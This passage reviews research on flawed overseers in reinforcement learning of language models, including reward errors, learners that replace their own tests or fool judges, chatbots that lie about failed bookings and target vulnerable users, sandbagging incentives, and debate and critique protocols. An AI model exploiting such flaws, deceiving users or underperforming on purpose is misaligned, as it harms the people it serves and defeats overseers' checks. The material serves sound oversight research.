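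The obvious harmful error is to reward a bad output more than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. A subtler error is to give a bad output a reward above the current average but below that of the best output. If the learner produces the bad output much more often than the best one, it can get stuck producing it for a long time.

The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. Suppose the best answer should get a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the learner starts with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. Its average reward V is −0.62. Under a perfect overseer, the best answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The mediocre answer comes to dominate and learning stalls. If the overseer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, V becomes −0.98 and only the best answer's logit grows.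 Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save arbitrarily much training if the best answer is improbable enough at the start.

The proof covers a single prompt and a simple kind of model, and it assumes the updates are calculated exactly. The researchers also tested a practical version by training a small Qwen model on prompts that imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for meeting one of them could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding only complete success could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some further tests, partial credit succeeded where all-or-nothing rewards failed, so these results aren't a general argument against partial credit.

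If errors differ this much in their effects, counting them should predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues tested this by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy, which is how often a reward model puts the preferred answer first, with a version that doesn't count a ranking as wrong if every worse answer scores below the learner's average reward. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the best learner, but its rank correlation with the learner's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The true reward in these tests was the score of another reward model, so part of the mismatch may come from that model's errors.

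### Errors that coincide with the learner's

Some training methods have no outside overseer and reward the learner for agreeing with its own most common answer. Every wrong label is then an answer the learner already gives, and training rewards it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained Qwen3 models this way on mathematics, and the models improved at first and then rapidly got worse. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the collapse, because training reinforced the wrong ones. When the researchers left the wrongly labelled problems out of training, performance stayed stable.

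They also asked which wrong labels most need correcting. Their measure is the distance between two lists of advantages, one calculated with the true answer and the other with the label. In the example of eight answers above, the distance is 5.3 when the label is the learner's common wrong answer and 2.8 when it is a number the learner never gives. With a limited budget for true labels, correcting the problems with the largest distances worked best. The other ways of choosing problems, including random choice, still ended in collapse.

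Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, offer a simpler measure of whether an overseer's errors fall where the learner already errs. For each question, L is 1 if the training label is wrong, and M is 1 if the learner answers wrongly before training:

δ = P(L = 1 | M = 1) − P(L = 1 | M = 0)

Suppose the learner gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and 20 of the 100 labels are wrong. If 6 of the wrong labels fall among the 30 and 14 among the other 70, the probability of a wrong label is 0.2 in both groups and δ is zero. If all 20 fall among the 30, δ is 0.67. The error rate is 20% either way, but in the second case most of the questions on which the learner needs help have wrong labels.

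Kaya and colleagues used the measure to explain why their method outperformed others at improving a model without human labels. The model, BAGEL-7B, interprets and generates images. In their method, the model invents a question and an answer and generates an image to fit them, so the label doesn't depend on the model's ability to answer the original question. About 12% of the resulting labels were wrong, and δ was −6.5 percentage points. With methods that reward majority agreement or the model's own judgement, 33% to 38% of labels were wrong, and δ ranged from +22 to +79 points. In one dataset of photographs and questions from blind people, the majority answer was "unanswerable" in 99.2% of training steps, even though many of the questions had answers.

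After training with the new method, the model correctly answered 14.4% of the questions it had first got wrong and wrongly answered 2.0% of those it had first got right. With the best rival method, the figures were 9.3% and 2.0%. These results can't show that δ made the difference, because the new method also had about a third as many wrong labels. Testing that would require varying δ while holding the error rate constant. The measure also ignores whether the label and the learner are wrong in the same way, so it treats active and inactive wrong labels alike. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which labels were wrong.

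### What to report besides the error rate

The rate still matters when the kind of error stays the same. As Zhu and Kang raised the share of model-generated wrong keys from 10% to 100%, the loss of accuracy grew from 1.5% to 9.8%. But a reader can't tell from the rate alone whether a learner will average the errors out, copy them or be unaffected, so experimenters should report enough detail alongside the rate to distinguish these cases.

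To describe the pattern of errors, a report should start with separate false positive and false negative rates for each recognisable kind of output, including the worst one. It should also state whether the overseer judges a repeated case afresh each time or always makes the same mistake on it.

Other measurements depend on the learner, so experimenters have to repeat them for each model they train:

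- How often the learner produces outputs that the overseer wrongly accepts, at the start of training and again later. This separates active errors from inactive ones, and shows whether the learner is moving towards the overseer's mistakes.
- How well the learner can predict the overseer's verdicts on cases that the overseer gets wrong. Agreement there that rises during training is a sign of copying.
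- How far the overseer's errors overlap with the learner's own, by δ or a similar measure, and how often both give the same wrong answer.

Finally, experimenters need to check that the errors they introduced are really errors. Earlier studies had reported that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. When Zhu and Kang looked at 20 supposedly wrong keys from one of those datasets, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the dataset, and models trained on the remaining wrong keys no longer did almost as well as models trained on correct ones.

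## Whether learners exploit an overseer's flaws unprompted

In the mathematics experiments, using the learner's most common mistake as the answer key let researchers ensure that the overseer's errors affected training. An experimenter who plants some other flaw, such as a weakness in a grading program, usually can't be sure that the learner will come across it.

Ordinary training has led learners to planted flaws in some experiments but not in others. If it does so reliably, researchers need only put errors in the overseer and see which protocols still produce good work. Otherwise, a good result may only mean that the learner never tried the behaviour that the protocol was supposed to stop.

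### Learners that found the flaw

An early demonstration used chatbots that learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. These simulated users rated some harmful answers highly. For example, a user tempted by drugs approved of encouragement, and a user booking a flight disliked hearing about an error but couldn't see whether the booking had gone through. Each round of training used newly collected conversations and their ratings, and the model could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its answers.

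Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In a simulated therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

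These flaws may have been unusually easy to find. A slightly more encouraging answer can get a slightly better rating, so the learner could approach the harmful behaviour gradually. Williams and colleagues also did not test with real users, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic.

A grading program offers less of a gradual path, because an answer either gets past the tests or doesn't. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still learned to exploit a planted weakness in every training run. The weakness let the model's code replace the tests meant to check it. The prompt named the testing function but didn't mention the weakness. Before training, the model exploited the weakness or tried to in 0.09% of answers, or about once every four training steps at 256 answers per step. After 80 to 100 steps, it was exploiting the weakness regularly. After 200 steps, the trained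 models exploited it on about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Copies trained without the weakness almost never did either.

The team avoided asking the model to cheat. Many earlier experiments had told the model to exploit flaws or fine-tuned it on examples, whereas developers often see models exploit flaws without being asked. The team also avoided incorrect tests and hints at wrong answers, because a model that goes along with these may just be confused about its instructions. In their set-up, a correct solution always earned full reward. The result still depended on the prompt's wording. In a single run with a prompt that explained how the tests worked, the final exploitation rate was only about 21%.

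### Learners that did not

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, reports the opposite. The group built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of flaw, each with its own faulty grader. A secure grader marked the same answers, so the gap between the two scores measured exploitation. The problem descriptions contained clues to the flaws, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

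The group worked mainly with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the training settings and the mix of flaws, and in some runs gave the model feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run the group gives as an example, the measure of exploitation rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that rise came from honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

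*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) reports a similar result with a simpler task. The learner had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the file that stated the puzzle and the file that tested the answer. The researchers took eight models in their released form and trained them by reinforcement learning. Only two learned to tamper with the files, while the others got better at the puzzle.

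Model family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 models were quick to exploit the replaceable tests but slow to exploit EleutherAI's flaws. The number of flaws probably matters too. The tests could be replaced in every problem, so a single successful exploit reinforced a trick that worked everywhere. EleutherAI used 26 kinds of flaw, so a learner had to discover many separate tricks or generalise from one to the next. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to generalise in this way.

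### How often the learner meets the flaw

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can predict which flaw a learner will exploit. Their learner, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered mathematics problems, and another language model judged each answer against a reference. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as a bare claim to be correct. The researchers studied 14 kinds of empty answer and calculated an exposure for each:

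exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers per training step (256), p is how often the untrained learner gives that kind of answer, and FPR is the judge's false positive rate for it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. If the learner gives one kind of empty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts half of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 5.1. If the learner gives another kind only 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of them, the exposure is 2.3.

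Left to itself, the learner gave only 19 empty answers in about 175,000, so even a judge that accepted all of them would start with an exposure below 0.03. No exploitation developed in three control runs of 300 steps, although they used the most vulnerable judge in the study. The researchers then fine-tuned the learner to give each kind of empty answer 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the time, and trained it against seven judges. Exploitation developed in 12 of these 33 runs. In all 12, the learner first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest false positive rate in only six of them.

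The judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether learners would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time on a fixed test and another 93.3%. On hard problems, learners exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the empty answers that these learners gave.

In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. But the model that replaced its own tests began with about 0.23 attempts per step, and exploitation still took over. The experiments differed in task, model and learning rate, among other things, so the threshold from the main runs doesn't carry over to other set-ups.

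Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, examined how the training set-up affects how soon a model comes to exploit flaws often. They collected 325 runs on coding problems with two kinds of flaw, one of them the replaceable tests, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited the flaw. A model that exploited a flaw more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. Models did reach it sooner when more answers were sampled per problem, probably because rare exploits were more likely to turn up and earn a reward.

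This is compatible with exposure being a good predictor, because Lyu and colleagues compared flaws within a run, under the same training settings, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings. Onset also varies by chance. Deng and colleagues repeated the same training ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. Their predictions were off by about 24% on average. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that none would occur.

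Learners can also come to meet a flaw more often as they improve at the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as the overseer and added a known bias to its score:

reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

A second judge set b to 1 if the answer had a favoured feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, expressions of good wishes, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers tested each feature on an instruction-following task and a medical one. The learner exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. The exceptions were good wishes in the instruction-following task and the format in the medical task. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks.

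To explain when exploitation began, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones have it, the ratio is (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.1 / 0.9), or 2.25. In the two runs with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, exploitation began after step 450. In the three with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, it began by step 116. When a feature tends to accompany good answers, rewarding good answers makes it more common, and the learner then collects the bonus more often. This is only a correlation across six runs, but it suggests that learners find a flaw sooner when the feature it rewards is more closely associated with good answers.

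### How much the flaw pays

The bonus was the same size in all eight of those combinations, so a large reward alone doesn't guarantee exploitation. The benefit of an exploit also depends on the problem, because GRPO rewards each answer relative to its group. An exploit can gain more on a hard problem, where it may be the only answer that gets any reward, than on an easy one, where correct answers get just as much.

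Lyu and colleagues compared training on problems that the learner usually failed with training on problems that it usually solved. All the exploitation occurred on the hard problems, where an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage that it did on the easy ones. Some flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 had no effect on the easy problems. The comparison is imperfect because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources. Deng and colleagues found that giving learners easy problems first made exploitation take over earlier than under many other orderings. They suggest that this ordering concentrates the hard problems later in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits that the learner has discovered.

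The reward from exploiting a flaw also changes as the learner's behaviour changes. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, one exploit took over first and was later replaced by another that the judge accepted more often. Blocking one flaw can also lead learners to another. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the exploit that had won in an earlier run, learners took longer to exploit anything and then settled on a different flaw. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues removed conversations that another model had flagged as harmful, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about failed bookings but began to discourage users from booking at all. If a learner avoids a planted flaw, the experimenter still has to check what the learner did instead.

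### The learner's prior habits

Earlier training can make a learner much more likely to try an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues prepared their models for the number puzzle by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. As is common, they kept every solution that passed the tests, so about 1.2% of the examples showed o4-mini cheating. After this fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, two models that had not cheated before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached peak exploitation rates of 80% to 90%. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B barely exploited the flaw.

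The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the tests, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Anthropic's hidden-objective model had shown a related effect, picking up its habits partly from documents about them.

EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find these flaws, so they differed in their tendency to exploit them unprompted.

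*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured this inclination in 12 finished models, including some much larger ones, without training them further. The models played text games, such as word puzzles and auctions, and could access simulated computer files. The researchers placed opportunities to cheat in the files and game rules. Every action passed through a program written to detect and record any use of these opportunities, so no person or model had to judge whether cheating had occurred. In the prompt, the researchers encouraged the models to win but did not ask them to cheat.

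They counted a model as exploiting a flaw if it did so at least once in a series of three games. Averaged over the four kinds of flaw, the rate was 17.2%, with a range from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast:

| Planted opportunity | Average rate | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| Use a bug in the game's rules | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
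| Read the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Alter what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

How often a model exploited one kind of flaw poorly predicted how often it exploited another. GLM-5.1, for example, read the opponent's instructions in 60% of series but altered what the opponent saw in only 5.7%. In further tests with five of the leading models, exploitation generally rose as the games got harder and fell as the researchers hid the answer file more carefully. Explicitly forbidding exploits made them less frequent but did not eliminate them. Models that had exploited a flaw once in a series almost always did so again.

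Some of these cases may not have been cheating. The main prompts didn't forbid opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. But even if only a minority were deliberate, these models would try such exploits at a far higher rate than Qwen3-4B's initial 0.09%. If developers trained them further on tasks with similar flaws, the models would probably find those flaws quickly. EleutherAI's difficulties with small models are therefore poor evidence that larger ones wouldn't exploit an overseer's flaws.

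### Interpreting a run without exploitation

Pairing a flawed overseer with an ordinary learner can be a sufficient test if the learner comes to exploit the flaw, because the experimenter can then compare how well different protocols prevent this. If the learner doesn't exploit the flaw even without a protocol, the experiment can't show that the protocol works. The experimenter should first check, over several runs, that the same learner exploits the same flaw when the overseer has no protocol.

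If that check fails, measuring how often the learner produces the exploit can help explain why. Lyu and colleagues also built a judge that accepted any answer not written in the required format. Their learner began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers, which confirmed that the training could produce exploitation. With ordinary judges, they had to fine-tune the learner to produce the exploits. Fine-tuning makes it possible to test the overseer, but the result no longer shows whether the learner would have found the flaw without it.

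The word-guessing study used an adversarial incentive in some runs but not others. Such an incentive doesn't guarantee that the learner will find a flaw either, because the learner can't be rewarded for an exploit it never tries.

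## Both placements in one experiment, and what each costs

The word-guessing study, *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (April 2025), tested each flawed overseer with both an ordinary learner and an adversarial one on the same task. This separates the effect of the learner's incentive from the effect of the overseer's flaw.

### The game and its overseers

The task is a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner guesses which words on the table it refers to. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. The guesser is an embedding model, which represents words as lists of numbers and calculates how similar two words are. It guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad word. The true reward is the number of good words guessed before that.

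The learner, which gives the clue, is Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers first fine-tuned it on clues drawn at random from a list of 3,587 words, so that its initial clues would not depend on the game, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

Each overseer is a program that can ask the embedding model only one kind of question: which of two words is more similar to the clue? There are four main versions:

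- **Robust.** It finds the bad word most similar to the clue and counts the good words that are more similar still. This gives the true reward exactly.
- **Lazy.** It skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes scores a clue too low.
- **Negligent.** It skips two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scores a clue too high. A weaker version skips one.
- **Biased.** It multiplies the similarity of two of the four bad words by 0.5, which also leads to scores that are too high.

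Suppose the clue is "ocean". The good words and their similarities to the clue are whale 0.62, ship 0.55, salt 0.50, glass 0.38, crown 0.22 and piano 0.15. The bad words are beach 0.45, fork 0.30, engine 0.20 and lamp 0.10. The guesser picks whale, ship and salt, then picks beach and stops.

| Overseer | How it judges "ocean" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Counts the good words above beach | 3 |
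| Lazy, skipping ship and piano | Counts only whale and salt | 2 |
| Negligent, skipping beach and lamp | Counts the good words above fork | 4 |
| Biased against beach and lamp | Lowers beach to 0.225, so also counts the words above fork | 4 |

The lazy and negligent overseers stop before the end of a list. If the learner sees the words in the same order, it can learn which ones don't count, so these errors are probably systematic.

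### Which flaws the protocols cover

Under direct scoring, the overseer works out the score without help. Under consultancy, the learner also lists the good words it is aiming for, and the overseer decides whether the guesser will pick all of them. A lazy overseer no longer has to go through the good words, so its laziness does no harm. But the overseer still has to look for bad words that the guesser might pick first, and a negligent overseer will miss some.

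In the critiques protocol, a second model trained alongside the learner makes three claims, such as "beach will come before glass". The overseer rejects the learner's list if any claim is right. The overseer no longer has to search through the bad words, so this protocol covers negligence as well as laziness. The researchers consider it roughly equivalent to a one-turn debate.

Neither protocol corrects for bias, because the overseer still has to compare two words. If the learner lists whale, ship, salt and glass, the critic can correctly object that beach (0.45) comes before glass (0.38). The negligent overseer checks this claim and rejects the list. The biased overseer scores beach at 0.225, below glass, and dismisses the critique. The researchers suggest that pooling judgements could help if people have different biases. If people share a bias, the protocol would have to reward the model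 for correcting it, which they think would be very difficult. They therefore call for more research on how people are biased in their final judgements.

### The adversarial incentive

The learner's reward combines two scores:

R = Ro + α(Ro − Rr)

Ro is the overseer's score, Rr is the reference overseer's score, and α sets the strength of the incentive. An honest clue that both overseers score at 4 earns a reward of 4 whatever α is. A deceptive clue with Ro = 4 and Rr = 2 also earns 4 when α is 0, but it earns 4 + 0.75 × (4 − 2) = 5.5 when α is 0.75. The deceptive clue therefore earns more than the honest one only for an adversarial learner.

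The same formula shows how much of the overseer's score an adversarial learner will give up to deceive. The learner's reward is (1 + α)Ro − αRr, so at α = 0.75 it falls by 1.75 for each point lost from the overseer and rises by 0.75 for each point taken off the reference score. Losing one point from the overseer therefore raises the learner's reward only if the reference score falls by more than 2.33 points. At α = 0.375, the reference score must fall by more than 3.67 points.

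Under direct scoring, Rr is the true reward. Consultancy and critiques need a different reference because their overseers only accept or reject a list, and the researchers had to turn that verdict into a number. They first gave an accepted list one point per word and a rejected list zero. If a learner had three words it was sure of, adding a fourth gained one point if that word was right and lost three if it was wrong, so adding it raised the expected score only when the learner was more than 75% confident in it. The trained models became so cautious that they listed a single word.

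The researchers replaced this with a reward that grows exponentially with the list's length. In simplified form, if each extra word multiplies the reward by b and a rejected list earns nothing, adding another word is worthwhile when the learner's confidence is above 1/b, however long the list is. They adjusted b during training to avoid favouring short or long lists. Because this reward isn't on the same scale as the number of words guessed, Rr comes from a flawless overseer that also uses the exponential scale. For critiques, they used the robust consultancy overseer, which ignores the critiques, so that a learner that got past the overseer because of poor critiques would also earn the bonus.

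### What the learner did

The researchers tested each trained learner on 4,096 random games. They also built a search program that sampled eight clues at random, chose the list and critiques that would earn the most reward for each clue, and kept the clue with the highest reward. In each cell below, the first figure is without the incentive and the second is with α = 0.75.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score | Overseer's score | Overseer accuracy | True score of the search |
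|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Robust | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.29 / 3.29 | 100% / 100% | 3.09 / 3.09 |
| Direct | Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 2.40 / 2.30 | 49% / 66% | 2.85 / 1.58 |
| Direct | Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 4.22 / 4.00 | 43% / 25% | 2.16 / 1.12 |
| Direct | Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 4.26 / 3.94 | 41% / 22% | 2.24 / 1.16 |
| Consultancy | Robust or lazy | 3.11 / 3.11 | 1.46 / 1.46 | 100% / 100% | 3.11 / 3.11 |
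| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.10 / 2.04 | 71% / 67% | 2.16 / 1.09 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.14 / 2.12 | 71% / 65% | 2.20 / 1.13 |
| Critiques | Robust, lazy or negligent | 2.95 / 2.87 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 91% / 91% | 3.07 / 3.07 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 / 2.40 | 1.90 / 2.12 | 72% / 65% | 2.25 / 1.16 |

In consultancy and critiques, the overseer's score for a list is the number of words on it if the overseer accepted the list and zero otherwise, so these scores are not comparable with those under direct scoring.

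The ordinary learner exploited the negligent overseer even without any incentive. Under direct scoring, the overseer gave the learner's clues a score of 4.22, when their true score was 2.78. Adding the incentive lowered the true score by 1.05, to 1.73, but lowered the overseer's score by only 0.22, to 4.00, so a developer who saw only the overseer's scores would have noticed little.

The incentive also made the benefit of critiques much clearer. With an ordinary learner, replacing direct scoring with critiques raised the negligent overseer's result from 2.78 to 2.95, a gain small enough to be due to chance. With an adversarial learner, it raised the result from 1.73 to 2.87.

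With the lazy overseer, the incentive lowered the true score without making the overseer overrate anything. In the example above, "ocean" gets 2 from the lazy overseer and 3 from the reference overseer, so it earns 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. A clue that led the guesser only to whale and salt would earn the full 2, so the learner gains by giving up good words that the overseer wouldn't have counted. The search gave up so many of these words that the lazy overseer became 98% accurate, because its low scores were now correct. An experimenter who looked only at the true score could mistake this for deception. The researchers count an experiment as a failure only when the learner is much worse than the overseer thinks.

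*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* also concludes that reward hacking takes a stronger incentive to appear under the protocols than under direct scoring. Under direct scoring, the weaker negligent overseer and α = 0.375 were enough to lower the true score by about 0.65, while the overseer's score fell by about 0.05. Under consultancy, the researchers saw an effect only with the stronger flaw, when α = 0.75 lowered the true score by about 0.3.

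The search results cast doubt on this conclusion. With the negligent overseer and the incentive, the search scored 1.12 under direct scoring and 1.09 under consultancy, so the weakness was just as exploitable under consultancy. The biased overseer was also exploitable under critiques, where the search's score fell to 1.16 and the trained learner's only to 2.40. The trained learner probably hadn't found the worst clues these overseers would accept. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might have produced a larger effect, and they suspect that the search did more damage partly because it could exploit noise in the embedding model.

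### What the game leaves out

The code determines which flaws each protocol covers. A lazy consultancy overseer and a robust one give identical rewards, so the researchers started the duplicate runs, confirmed that the first few steps matched exactly, and stopped them. It was therefore certain before training began that consultancy covers laziness. The experiments could only show how much the protocols reduced performance and how learners exploited the remaining flaws.

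The results also come from one training run per setting, and the runs had not fully converged, so differences of a tenth of a point may be chance. For example, the researchers could not explain why the incentive slightly raised the overseer's score under critiques while lowering the true score.

The different scales can also hide errors. Under critiques, the learner came to list either no words or all six, because a longer list made the critic less likely to be right by chance. If the learner had always done one or the other, the overseer's average of 0.78 would mean that it accepted a full list in 13% of games. The reference overseer's average of 0.24 would mean that a full list should have been accepted in only 4%. The difference of 9 percentage points matches the reported accuracy of 91%. On that reading, most of the lists that the overseer accepted were wrong, although the clues were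 still good. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed the agent score difference as a common measure for different protocols, but it requires a judge that gives probabilities, which these overseers don't. The true score is the safest figure for comparing protocols in this game.

A commenter on the post points out another simplification. The critic in this game can't raise a convincing objection to a good answer, as critics can in critique and debate generally, because the best possible critique is to name the same bad word that determines the true reward. The commenter thinks this helps explain why the incentive had so little effect under critiques, and suggests mixing neutral words with the bad ones so that a critic could make a negligent overseer too pessimistic.

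One of the researchers replied that the biased overseer might already cover this case, since a critique is too convincing if the overseer overestimates how similar a bad word is to the clue. But the biased overseer in the experiments multiplied similarities by 0.5, which only underestimates them, so it could dismiss a valid critique but never accept a false one. A factor above 1 would have tested the commenter's concern.

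### An incentive to underperform

The same commenter distinguished two reasons to test an overseer adversarially. Experimenters may want to find and fix opportunities for reward hacking, or they may want to know whether the overseer can detect and correct sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The commenter thought that the study's incentive suited the first aim and proposed a different reward for the second:

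R = −Rr + λ min(0, Ro − F)

F is a floor for the overseer's score, and λ is the penalty for each point below it. The learner's goal is to do as badly as possible without letting the overseer's score fall below F. If F is 4 and λ is 10, an honest clue with both scores at 4 gets a reward of −4, and a deceptive one with Ro = 4 and Rr = 2 gets −2. A useless clue with Ro = 3 and Rr = 0 gets −10, because the overseer scores it one point below the floor.

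The floor should be high enough that ordinary training doesn't restore normal performance once the adversarial reward is gone. If the overseer already gives the sandbagging learner the highest score training could reach, further training won't correct the sandbagging. The commenter predicted that such a learner would exploit the lazy overseer. The study's incentive had a similar effect under direct scoring, where the learner gave up words the lazy overseer skipped.

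The researcher asked, while unsure about the details, whether catching sandbagging requires an example of the same base model doing better. In Codenames, the robust overseer produced one, a learner that scored 3.29. On a task that nobody can check, developers wouldn't know how well the model could have done. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a partial solution. Training models to do well on one task where they sandbagged often made them stop sandbagging on others, but training on tasks where they were already trying generally did not. Developers might therefore not need good examples for every task, but they would need them for some of the tasks where the model sandbags.

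### A larger experiment with trained critics

The game could not produce false critiques that work, but a larger experiment at Google DeepMind produced them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics problems. The overseer was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so its errors came from limited ability instead of a written rule. It judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward r was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate runs, the model being trained also played a critic, which saw the solution and received 1 − r. If the overseer accepted a solution six times out of eight, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

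Without a critic, the learner's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 72.6% |
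| Overseer with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the overseer's verdicts and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic's reward doesn't depend on ground truth, so a critic gets as much reward for getting a correct solution rejected as for exposing a wrong one. It exploited the overseer too. In early runs without a length limit, the critic's comments grew long and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy then collapsed. The team had to penalise critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This penalty may also have kept the critic from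 explaining subtle errors. An experiment in which critiques can't mislead the overseer therefore leaves out what may be the protocol's main danger.

The team also weakened the overseer by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened overseer was most accurate when the solver could reply to the critic, less accurate with the critic alone, and least accurate with neither. The solver's reply had not helped the normal overseer, but it raised the weakened overseer's accuracy almost to the level the normal overseer had reached with a critic.

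To place a fault in the learner as well, the team instructed the solver to give wrong answers. In some runs with the weakened overseer, they also told the critic to lead the overseer to the wrong verdict. The solver's accuracy started very low, but training brought it to about the same peak as without the instruction. The team thinks solving the problem was an easier way to win. In the runs without a critic, the solver stopped following the instruction after roughly the first 20% of training. The instructed critic, however, kept inventing errors, which made the overseer less accurate, although the solver still improved.

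An instruction sets only the learner's initial behaviour, which the reward can then train away. The Codenames incentive is part of the reward, so it pushes the learner towards deception throughout training. The instruction therefore tests whether oversight can correct a learner that starts out behaving badly, while the incentive tests whether bad behaviour can satisfy the overseer. Kenton and colleagues call their instructed misalignment a relatively mild test and leave learned misalignment to future work.

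### Ground truth during training or only afterwards

Experimenters who pair a flawed overseer with an ordinary learner need the true reward only to measure the result. Kenton and colleagues therefore kept their answer key out of training, except in the comparison run, where they trained on correct answers. Experimenters who use an adversarial incentive need a reference score for every output in training, because that score, Rr, is part of the reward.

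Having the reference overseer judge every output takes little effort in Codenames, since that overseer is another program. With human experts, it could take too long. A run of 500 steps with 256 outputs per step produces 128,000 outputs. At one minute each, experts would need more than 2,100 hours to judge them all, compared with about 67 hours for a test sample of 4,000.

One substitute is another model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains adversarial learners against three leading reward models and uses a second reward model to detect abnormal answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge in place of ground truth on tasks without clear answers, but only to measure results.

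A stand-in's errors matter more when they enter the reward. If the overseer correctly gives a clue 4 but the reference overseer mistakenly gives it 2, the learner earns 5.5, the same reward it would get for actually deceiving the overseer. The learner may then learn to produce good outputs that the reference overseer underrates, and the experimenters will blame the wrong overseer.

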